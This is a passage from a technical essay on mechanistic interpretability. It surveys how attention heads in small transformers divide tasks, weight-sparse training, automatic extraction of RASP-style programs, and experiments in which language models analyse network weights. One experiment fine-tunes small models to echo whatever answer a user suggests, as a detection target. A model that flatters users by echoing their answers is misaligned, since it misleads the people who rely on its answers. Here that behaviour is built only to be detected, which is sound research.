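| The same, with more lists removed | 2.2–2.4 | 2.2–2.7 | Copy suppression |
| The same, with still more removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One head sorts |
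| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to a maximum of 21–27 | 5.2 | 10.8–11.0 | Vocabulary splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to a maximum of 12–19 | 5.1–5.2 | 7.6–10.5 | Copy suppression |
| Ten numbers, gaps from 2 to a maximum of 6–11 | 4.0–5.1 | 2.0–6.8 | One head sorts |
| 13 to 22 numbers | 2.3–3.7 | 2.6–8.7 | Vocabulary splitting |
| 23 or 25 numbers | 2.0–2.2 | 1.9–2.3 | One head sorts |

For each method of generating the lists, more varied gaps favour splitting. But the mean and variance of the gaps can't fully explain the results. With a mean gap of 2.2 and a variance of 2.2 or 2.3, lists of ten led to copy suppression and lists of 23 led to one-head sorting. Some boundaries are also suspiciously sharp, such as the one between variances of 10.5 and 10.8, and different seeds sometimes gave different results on the same data.

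The order of training also matters. A model that had split its vocabulary switched to copy suppression after more training on closely spaced lists, but a copy-suppressing model didn't switch back when trained on the ordinary lists.

Additional heads take on different roles rather than equal shares of the vocabulary. With three heads, two split the vocabulary and the third ended up suppressing. With four, one head eventually copied the whole vocabulary, two made minor adjustments, and one suppressed.

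### What copy suppression does

The sorting model copies a number with one head and suppresses it with another, which is odd. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced the suppressing head's output with its average, accuracy did not change, but the loss rose slightly and the output probabilities became more spread out. The suppressing head therefore makes the model more confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, there is evidence that copy suppression reduces overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that in both models copy suppression adjusts confidence to match accuracy, which is close to 100% in the sorting model.

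Adding the heads' tables together makes this result more puzzling. Suppose the copying head has 12 on its diagonal and gives weights of 0.8 to the right number and 0.2 to its closest competitor. The right number then leads by 7.2. If a second head has −2 on its diagonal and the same attention, the lead falls to 6. The second head increases the lead only if it attends more to the competitor than to the right number. For example, if it gives 0.4 to the right number and 0.6 to the competitor, the lead becomes 7.6.

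So the dark diagonal and identical attention alone can't explain the extra confidence. It could come from small differences between the QK tables or off-diagonal OV entries, or from the final layer normalisation, which rescales the heads' combined output. The heat maps show that the second head suppresses, but explaining why this helps requires a calculation that includes both heads.

In another experiment, some neighbouring numbers in the training answers were randomly swapped. The two OV tables again became roughly opposite, but the QK tables differed. The QK tables therefore need checking, because the OV tables alone would suggest ordinary copy suppression.

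### Four ways to count symbols

The unique-token counter in *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* reads ten symbols, each from a to j, and outputs how many different symbols appear. Each second-layer head handles particular symbols, as in the model that finds the first unrepeated character, but here the heads also use different mechanisms.

| Symbols | Second-layer head | What the first layer does | How the second-layer head adds to the count |
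|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0 | No other symbol attends to b, and b attends only to itself or the start token | It attends to b if present and otherwise to the start token |
| f | 1 | f attends mostly to itself | It attends to f if present and otherwise to d, g or h |
| a, d, g, h | 2 | Each head copies one of these symbols to nearly all later positions | It attends to a late position, which holds a record of all four |
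| c, e, i, j | 3 | Each head writes one of these symbols to the answer position | Its attention to the start token falls |

The count must go up by one whether b appears once or five times. Head 0's attention weights on all copies of b sum to one, so its output is the same for any number of copies. This output differs from the output for the start token by about one step of the count.

In the last mechanism, which would be very hard to guess from an OV table, the first-layer heads change the predicted count by cancelling part of a query, although they seem to pass information about c, e, i and j to the output. The start token's OV row favours low counts, and the answer position normally attends to it strongly. For each of the four symbols, the first-layer heads write a vector that points almost opposite to the normal query. As more of the symbols appear, the match between the query and the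 start token drops from 19.2 to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6, so the model attends less to the start token and predicts a higher count.

Each first-layer head also performs two functions. Head 0, for instance, copies a to later positions and writes i to the answer position. Averaging over all positions would mix the two functions.

Ablation provides good evidence for the division into four groups. Replacing one second-layer head's output with its average made every answer wrong on lists containing that head's symbols and left every answer right on lists without them. The wrong answers were too low by about the number of different symbols in the group. These results don't show that the task requires this division, because the puzzle provides only one trained model.

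### A task that one head cannot solve

A toy version of a name-reference task shows that the division between heads can be necessary. In ordinary English, the task is to complete "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* receive only two different names, a repeat of one of them and a marker, and must output the name that appears once. For example, the answer is A for A, B, B and B for A, B, A.

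A one-head model gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. A single head that only copies provably fails. If its attention depends only on position, answering A, B, B correctly requires more attention on the first position than on the other two combined. Answering A, B, A correctly requires the same of the second position, and both conditions can't hold at once. Letting the names affect the attention scores doesn't help, because the model must also solve the same lists with the names swapped.

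Two heads can solve the task together because one can lower logits that the other raises. If one head adds 1 to the logit of each name in the first two positions and another subtracts 0.5 from the logit of the name in the third, the name that appears once has a logit of 1, the repeated name has 0.5, and every other name has 0.

The trained two-head model reached 100% accuracy with a similar solution. The first head attends about equally to the first two names and writes roughly their sum, correct + incorrect. The second head attends to the repeated name in the third position and to the other name, and writes roughly the difference, correct − incorrect. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one. The two heads had four dimensions each and the one-head model's head had eight, so that model didn't fail for lack of dimensions.

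The two heads' roles overlap slightly, since the second head also writes partly in the direction of the sum. Its attention can't be split exactly equally between the two names, because its output would then be the same whichever name was correct. Adding the two heads' OV tables would not explain the model, because the heads attend differently.

The solution to the same task can also be divided between layers. A two-layer model with one head per layer solved the task mainly through Q- and V-composition. Removing either lowered accuracy by more than 90 percentage points, while removing K-composition lowered it by about 27.

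### Different weights for the same task

Work on bracket languages offers a more general argument against reading parts of a model separately. In these languages, every opening bracket needs a closing bracket of the same type in the right order, so [ ] is valid and [ ( ] ) is not. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can find the next closing bracket without using the obvious method of attending to the last unmatched opening bracket.

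Wen and colleagues studied two-layer models whose first layer records only each bracket's type and depth. Such a model can predict perfectly at any length only if the contributions of every matched pair cancel in the second layer, which they call the balance condition. Many attention patterns satisfy it, including uniform attention. Suppose [ contributes v, ( contributes u, and ) contributes −u. After the prefix [(), the uniform average is v/3. Layer normalisation removes the effect of dividing by 3, and a later MLP layer can use v to determine that if a closing bracket comes next, it must be ].

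A head with a flat attention pattern can therefore still be important. Here the head tracks the unmatched brackets, which is possible because of cancellation in the values.

Ordinary training also produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points and measured the squared difference between their second-layer patterns on one sequence. The average was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. All the models were at least 97% accurate on sequences like those in training. When the first layer was fixed, the average fell to 0.24. Much of the variety may therefore come from the first layer, which is a good reason to analyse the two layers together.

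Wen and colleagues also applied the balance condition in training by penalizing the model if its predictions changed when a balanced group of brackets came first. This improved accuracy on sequences about 16 times longer than the training sequences.

Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers with quite different functions can share a weight matrix. The proof obtains both transformers by deleting weights from a much larger random network, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens in small trained models. It does rule out any general method of identifying a model's function from a single matrix. This objection applies less to QK and OV tables because each combines several matrices, and Wen and colleagues say that their results don't contradict circuit-level work.

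### Looking for what the models share

When weights differ between seeds, researchers can look for something that stays the same. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers on sequences of four symbols, in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. The models' weights had almost no similarity, but each model's 64-dimensional hidden state contained a three-dimensional subspace, or "core", that was enough for the task by itself. Removing this core reduced accuracy to chance.

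The method is used to find directions in which the hidden state varies and to which the output is sensitive. It puts the centred hidden states for many inputs in a matrix H and the output's sensitivities to small changes in those states in a matrix J. The SVD of H J^T ranks directions by both properties. A direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the output therefore ranks low, although an SVD of the hidden states alone would rank it high.

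The three cores were nearly perpendicular to each other, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99 after the best linear change of coordinates. Schiffman concludes that the models encode the same information in different coordinates.

That is probably right, but this task makes the agreement almost inevitable. Only the current symbol matters, so a good model needs just four internal states. Four points fit in three dimensions, where a linear map plus a shift can turn any four points into any other four, as long as neither set lies in a plane. The low similarity is also unsurprising, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary and two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an overlap of about 3/64, or 0.047. The cores' overlaps were between 0.02 and 0.04.

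Schiffman's three modular-addition models are a harder test. Their cores all represented numbers as rotations, but with different frequencies. With continued weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions as the models stored more redundant copies of the solution, although the number of dimensions needed to perform the task stayed the same.

Weight decay favours spreading the solution over many frequencies, provided that they use separate weights, because it penalises squares. One component of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while two components of size ½ provide the same total with a penalty of ¼ + ¼ = ½. A researcher who wants compact tables might do better to turn weight decay off once the model generalises, which kept the core small in Schiffman's experiments.

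A shared core identifies the information a task depends on, but not which head computes it or how. It also comes from hidden states on chosen inputs, so it can miss directions that matter only on unusual inputs.

### Features spread over heads

In language models, the most worrying possibility is attention superposition, in which several heads carry out one behaviour together and no single head shows it clearly. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported preliminary evidence for it from an 18-layer model. They replaced an attention layer with a trained multitoken transcoder, which has 100,000 features. Each feature detects something at one position and moves it to others, using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns.

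When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features became harder to interpret. This is some evidence for attention superposition, but features that can mix heads have more freedom, so they were likely to do somewhat better anyway. Jermyn and colleagues call the result a moderate reason to believe in attention superposition and ask readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting.

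Other experiments suggested that features are also spread across layers, and that what a head moves and where it attends depend on each other. If so, reading QK and OV tables separately could miss this dependence.

In *HeadVis*, a paper about a tool for inspecting heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) write that they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM" of one behaviour divided between several heads. They did find the reverse, one head with several behaviours. An early head in Claude Haiku 3.5 connects the two parts of a year such as 1776 and the parts of long words, and it also attends from one line break to an earlier one.

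An attention head can do several things without superposition because it can write in many directions and so keep its behaviours separate. The first-layer heads of the unique-token counter, which have two jobs each, are a small example. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its meanings.

### Reading the heads together

When heads have similar attention patterns, adding their OV tables together loses almost no information. If their patterns differ, a complete description requires an entry for every combination of query, source and output token, because the attention weight depends on the query and source tokens, and its effect depends on the source and output tokens. For 64 tokens, that is 262,144 entries per head, compared with 8,192 in the separate QK and OV tables combined.

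Even these larger tables can't be added across heads, because each head's softmax divides by a total that depends on the whole list. A researcher can still add the heads' contributions to the logits one list at a time, as with the paths through two layers. This also lets the errors from N and −N cancel, whereas bounding each head separately in the compact proofs would count them twice.

Multitoken transcoders can combine heads automatically, but they take the attention patterns from the original model. They can therefore show what information the heads move and where it goes, but not why the heads attend as they do, which Jermyn and colleagues consider the biggest remaining problem.

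### Training for sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model with fewer ways to divide its solution. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every matrix. They started with a dense model and gradually kept fewer entries. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

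Sparse and dense models were compared on 20 simple tasks by removing as much of each model as possible without exceeding a given loss. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with similar overall performance.

One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is active for either type of opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so its QK circuit finds the opening quote and its OV circuit copies its type, each through a single channel. The whole circuit has nine connections.

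Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head attends about equally to all previous tokens and averages a signal for opening brackets, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough. The first head's flat attention pattern has an important function, as in the bracket models of Wen and colleagues, but here the sparse weights make that function visible. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability.

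Sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, and their circuits still spread some concepts over several nodes. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that changes to the sparse model's signals would affect the dense model too. In two examples, such changes shifted the dense model's output in the expected direction, but they call the results preliminary.

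*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain single weights. It finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. Its claim to explain a large fraction of all weights is less impressive because that fraction includes the zeros, which need no explanation.

The extra computation would matter less for algorithmic models, which take little compute to train. But they are too small for such extreme sparsity. If only one in 1,000 weights were non-zero, the largest-number model would keep about eight of its 8,320. To keep 8,320 non-zero weights at that sparsity, it would need more than eight million weights in total. The sparse model would also be a new model, and its solution might not match the one the researcher set out to explain.

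## Extracting the algorithm automatically

Huang and colleagues study transformers trained in the ordinary way rather than sparse ones. They use software to search for a short program that behaves the same way as the model. The program is written in D-RASP, the language used earlier for the models that find the largest and the most frequent token. D-RASP is a variant of RASP, which other researchers designed in 2021 to describe what transformers compute.

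### A transformer written as a program

Every D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold one-hot vectors for the token and the position. As before, `select` gives attention scores, `aggregate` applies the softmax and averages, and `project` gives logits. One `aggregate` can add up the scores from several `select` operations. `element_wise_op` applies a function at each position separately, like an MLP layer.

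Leaving out scaling and biases, a model with one layer, one head and no MLP becomes the following program, where P is the matrix of position vectors:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=W_E W_Q W_K^T W_E^T)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=W_E W_Q W_K^T P^T)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=P W_Q W_K^T W_E^T)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=P W_Q W_K^T P^T)

a  = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
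b  = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)

logits1 = project(inp=token, op=W_E W_U)
logits2 = project(inp=pos,   op=P W_U)
logits3 = project(inp=a,     op=W_E W_V W_O W_U)
logits4 = project(inp=b,     op=P W_V W_O W_U)

prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4)
```

The table in `s1` is the QK circuit, the one in `logits3` is the OV circuit, and the one in `logits1` is the direct path. The other tables are their counterparts for positions.

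Each entry of the variable `a` holds the share of attention that one token received. The variables refer to tokens and positions instead of directions in the residual stream, so the size of the program doesn't depend on the stream's width. Huang and colleagues extracted programs of the same form from a 256-dimensional model that finds the most frequent character and a 16-dimensional model that does the same with only two characters.

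In a second layer, a `select` can also compare `token` with `a`. Its table then includes the first head's W_V W_O, which makes it the K-composition table.

### Why the exact program is so long

Like the path expansion, the exact program needs a separate variable for every route through the model. Huang and colleagues give a length of 56 lines for a one-layer model with four heads and 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer model with four heads per layer. We can reproduce both totals by assuming that each variable entering an MLP layer gets its own element-wise operation:

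| Layer | Variables at the start | Selects | Aggregates | Element-wise operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Each head compares every variable with itself and every other variable, so two variables need four selects per head. Each head then adds one new variable for every existing one, which brings the total from 2 to 10, and the MLP doubles that to 20. Because the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, the number of selects grows a hundredfold. The program ends with one `project` line for each variable and two more lines, presumably for a bias and the final softmax.

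Most of these lines have little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues pruned the two programs, which came from models that find the most frequent character, and both shrank to equivalent three-line programs.

### Shortening it

The software puts an adjustable gate on each input to a line and trains the gates to keep as few inputs as possible while keeping the program's predictions close to the original model's. It works in stages and prunes whole groups of lines early, so it never has to write out all 16 million. A stronger penalty on open gates gives a shorter program that usually matches the model less well. Huang and colleagues try several penalties and keep the shortest program that matches well enough.

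During the same step, they replace layer normalisation with a linear version that uses a constant vector instead of the input-dependent factor g/σ(x). This linear version folds completely into the neighbouring tables. Huang and colleagues use the term "linear layer norm assumption" for the claim that the replacement hardly changes the model's behaviour. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to work without layer normalisation and lost little performance. For a small model, one can test the assumption by making the replacement and checking whether the predictions change.

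The remaining steps make individual lines easier to read. The software tries to split each MLP operation into functions of one variable, then to replace each of these with a standard function from a library. One library function, for example, returns a one-hot vector marking the largest entry of its input. The software also tries to replace learned tables with standard ones, such as the identity matrix, written `k==q`, or a shifted identity, `k==q-1`, which makes a position attend to the one before it. If no standard table works, it looks for one with few non-zero entries, all whole numbers.

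Extraction counts as successful if the program matches the original model on at least 90% of random inputs. To match on an input, the program must agree with the model at every position where the model was trained, including where the model is wrong. If an input has 20 such positions and disagreements are independent, a 90% match requires agreement on about 99.5% of individual predictions.

### One program in full

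The program below comes from a model that reads brackets of a single type, nested at most four deep, with `a` for an opening bracket and `b` for a closing one. At every position, the model must predict which symbols could come next.

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selects, so attention is uniform and `a1` contains the share of each symbol so far, including the start token. The last line applies a sigmoid to each symbol separately, because more than one may be allowed.

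The main computation is in the second line, where the MLP compares the shares. For example, after the start token and `a a b`, the shares are 0.25 for the start token, 0.5 for `a` and 0.25 for `b`.

| Next symbol | Allowed when | After `a a b` |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | share of `a` − share of `b` < 4 × share of start token | Yes, 0.25 < 1 |
| `b` | share of `a` > share of `b` | Yes, 0.5 > 0.25 |
| End | The two shares are equal | No |

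The start token always appears exactly once, so its share is one divided by the length of the sequence, and dividing the other shares by it converts them to counts. After `a a a a`, the difference between the shares is 0.8, exactly four times the start token's 0.2, so the model doesn't allow another `a`.

The software didn't find a standard function for the second line. Huang and colleagues worked out the three rules by looking at what the learned function does with sample inputs. The 90% match therefore applies to the program with the learned function, and a version that uses the three inequalities instead would need to be tested separately.

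Other extracted programs contain mechanisms that researchers had previously found by hand. The program extracted from a model that copies strings without repeated tokens contains an induction head, written as one `select` with `k==q-1` followed by another with `k==q`, and no one had to pick out the heads first. Huang and colleagues extracted two different programs for strings in which tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens can't. One uses an element-wise operation to store three-token combinations, and the other uses only attention.

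In the sorting model, the extraction also shows how the model ends its output, which the QK and OV tables alone would not reveal. As long as the list contains a number larger than the current one, the MLP turns the head's mixture of tokens into a clear choice. If there is no larger number, attention spreads out over the list, and this causes the MLP to predict the end token.

### Where extraction fails

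Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 51 to 150. Earlier theory had suggested that a transformer generalises to longer inputs when a short RASP program can solve the task. They therefore expected extraction to work only for models that generalise to longer inputs. The table counts one model per task, the one that generalised best.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs | Extracted | Did not generalise | Extracted |
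|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The method extracted no programs from the six models that didn't generalise. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the models rather than the method, because a model that relies on a patchwork of shortcuts has no short program to extract. Keeping the original layer normalisation didn't make these models much easier to prune, so replacing it with a linear version can't be the only obstacle.

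That interpretation is plausible, but a failed extraction is weak evidence that no algorithm exists. Extraction also failed on five models that did generalise. One of these reads brackets nested at most three deep, and extraction failed on it because of the linear layer norm assumption. The models for depths of two, four and twelve all yielded similar counting programs, so it would be surprising if the model for depth three worked completely differently.

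The test is also harder for models that don't generalise. The program has to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including lengths at which the model makes mistakes. Those mistakes may follow no simple rule, even if the model uses a simple method for short inputs. When Huang and colleagues required a match only at the training lengths, some of these models yielded programs. The models that still did not are better candidates for having no short algorithm.

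### Models with known answers

When extraction fails on a trained model, no one can check whether there was a short program to find. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this problem by turning a RASP program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. If an analyst then fails to recover the program, the extraction method is at fault. Huang and colleagues note that several teams have tried to recover programs from Tracr's models.

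Success on a compiled model may be weak evidence that a method will work on trained ones. Tracr builds a model to follow a program step by step, whereas training can spread a solution over several heads and leave noise in every table.

Language models can now produce such test cases too. In a 2026 post, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without running any code, write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, repeated the experiment with similar results. They then had two language models translate Astra's network into Python without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

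This network, which isn't a transformer, is unusually easy to translate because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are non-zero and many of its units behave like on/off switches. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own design. Astra could use those networks' weights to identify where things were on the board, which a simple heat map also shows, but it mostly failed to identify how the games worked.

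### Language models that look for copying heads

Takehi and colleagues also asked Astra to analyse three transformers that predict text one character at a time. Astra saw only the four middle layers of each, without the embedding or unembedding. It named the training language correctly in all six attempts and listed exactly the heads that the researchers had measured as copying heads. Without a hint, it multiplied the heads' weight matrices together, as Elhage and colleagues do. But the post reported no controls and only two attempts per model.

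In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and wrote down the grading rules beforehand. He trained three new transformers, each with four layers of six heads, on Python code, English text and Japanese text in Roman letters. He then removed the token and position embeddings, the final layer normalisation and the unembedding, and gave the remaining 7.1 million weights neutral names. He also withheld the vocabulary sizes because they would have distinguished the models.

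Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run any layer on any input. It had to name the training language without a list of options and identify the copying and previous-token heads. Without W_E and W_U, it couldn't compute the QK and OV tables in terms of tokens, so it multiplied out W_Q W_K^T and W_V W_O, examined their eigenvalues and singular values, and compared the composition scores of pairs of heads with those of random matrices.

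To find out which heads were really copying heads, Kundu ran the complete models on random characters repeated twice. He scored each head by its attention from each character in the second copy to the character that came after its counterpart in the first. One head in each model scored above his threshold of 0.3.

| Training text | Measured copying head | Its score | Claude's most common answer | Runs that included the measured head |
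|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3.1 | 0.52 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.5 | 5 of 5 |
| Japanese in Roman letters | 3.2 | 0.36 | 3.2 | 5 of 5 |
| English | 3.3 | 0.57 | 3.0, 3.2, 3.3 | 5 of 5 |

Claude included the measured head in all 15 runs. This is weaker evidence for Python, where it named four of the six heads in the last layer. Someone who knew only that copying heads tend to be in the last layer, and picked the same numbers of heads there at random, would include all three measured heads about once in 18 tries. However, every head Claude named had a higher score than every head it left out. Random picks would achieve that for all three models only about once in 1,800 tries, so Claude was clearly getting information from the weights.

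The scores measure only attention, so they don't confirm that the heads copy what they attend to. Claude also seems to have relied on the textbook version of the circuit. It assumed that previous-token heads must be in the first layer, so it never found the Python model's strongest one, which is in the third.

When asked about the training language, Claude did no better than a fixed guess. It answered "English" in all 15 runs, which was right for the English model and wrong for the Python and Japanese models. It had found a useful clue, that the Python model seemed to use 75 to 100 distinct characters and the others only 26 to 38, but it explained the difference away. If only the English model had been tested, Claude's five correct answers out of five would have looked like a success.

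Kundu checked the transcripts and found no case of Claude breaking the rule against running the network. He didn't include an untrained transformer in this experiment. In three other experiments, on game-playing and image-generating networks, he included ten untrained networks, and Claude recognised all ten as untrained.

A further experiment used OV circuits on a real language model, Google's small Gemma 3 270M. Kundu fine-tuned three pairs of copies so that one model in each pair repeated whatever answer the user suggested. Claude identified that model from the weights in all six runs by computing OV tables and looking for late heads that copied answer labels such as "A" or "3". But the heads it named failed Kundu's test of whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion. When Claude could also look at attention patterns, it named different heads, and those heads passed. So there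 is no evidence yet that the OV tables led Claude to the heads responsible for the behavior.

### Reading numbers and guessing meanings

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) also shows the gap between finding structure and knowing what it means. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers as text, with no tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, Claude found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals.

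Ahmed then reordered the network's outputs and changed nothing else. Claude found the same two groups in their new places, but it named the classes as if they were still in the usual order, and all nine pairs it interpreted were wrong. When he shuffled the values within each weight matrix, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, though its confidence dropped from 90% to 45%. Ahmed ran each control only once, and tracing some 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. Even so, reordering the outputs is easy to run as a test and would also work on a small transformer, where a sound reading of the OV table should change with the labels.

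*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, compressing and writing weights. The best models could read small networks but could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one. This suggests that we shouldn't yet rely on a language model to decide whether a network has no short algorithm or just one that is hard to find.

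### Rebuilding a model from its description

A complete description of a model should let someone who has never seen the model rebuild it. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, using transformers whose weights were written by language models rather than learned through training. The 13 algorithmic tasks included sorting, multiplication and finding the greatest common divisor. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights in code, saw the accuracy on 200 examples, and revised the code 30 to 50 times. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples.

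Most of the models carry out a known algorithm. To find the greatest common divisor, the model repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two, until one is zero. It does this with a block of three ReLU units, repeated 1,000 times.

For the rebuilding test, Claude described the best model for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session then received only the description and the task. Two attempts per task produced 26 rebuilt models, all 100% accurate.

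That accuracy proves very little about the descriptions, because Claude had already shown that it could write a perfect model for each task without one. Mehta and colleagues therefore had it rebuild the models with no description. These control models averaged about 2,000 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 1.7 times for the models built from descriptions, so the descriptions did contain some information about how the originals were built. To check that the weights didn't come from the task's data, Mehta and colleagues also reran the code on altered data, and the weights stayed the same.

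Trained models would be a harder test. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examined 21 of the models that Mehta and colleagues' method produced for language tasks. In those models, 99% of the parameters are exactly zero, and 95% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. A 200-word summary can describe such a model almost completely but would have to leave out most of the detail in a table of trained weights.

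For the largest-number model, the test would need to measure more than overall accuracy. A model built from the description "attend to the largest number and copy it" would agree with the original on about 99.9% of lists, but so would a model built from the task description alone. The lists that the original gets wrong are more informative. If a description includes how slowly the original's attention scores rise and how poorly it copies numbers below 6, a model rebuilt from it should fail on some of the same lists.
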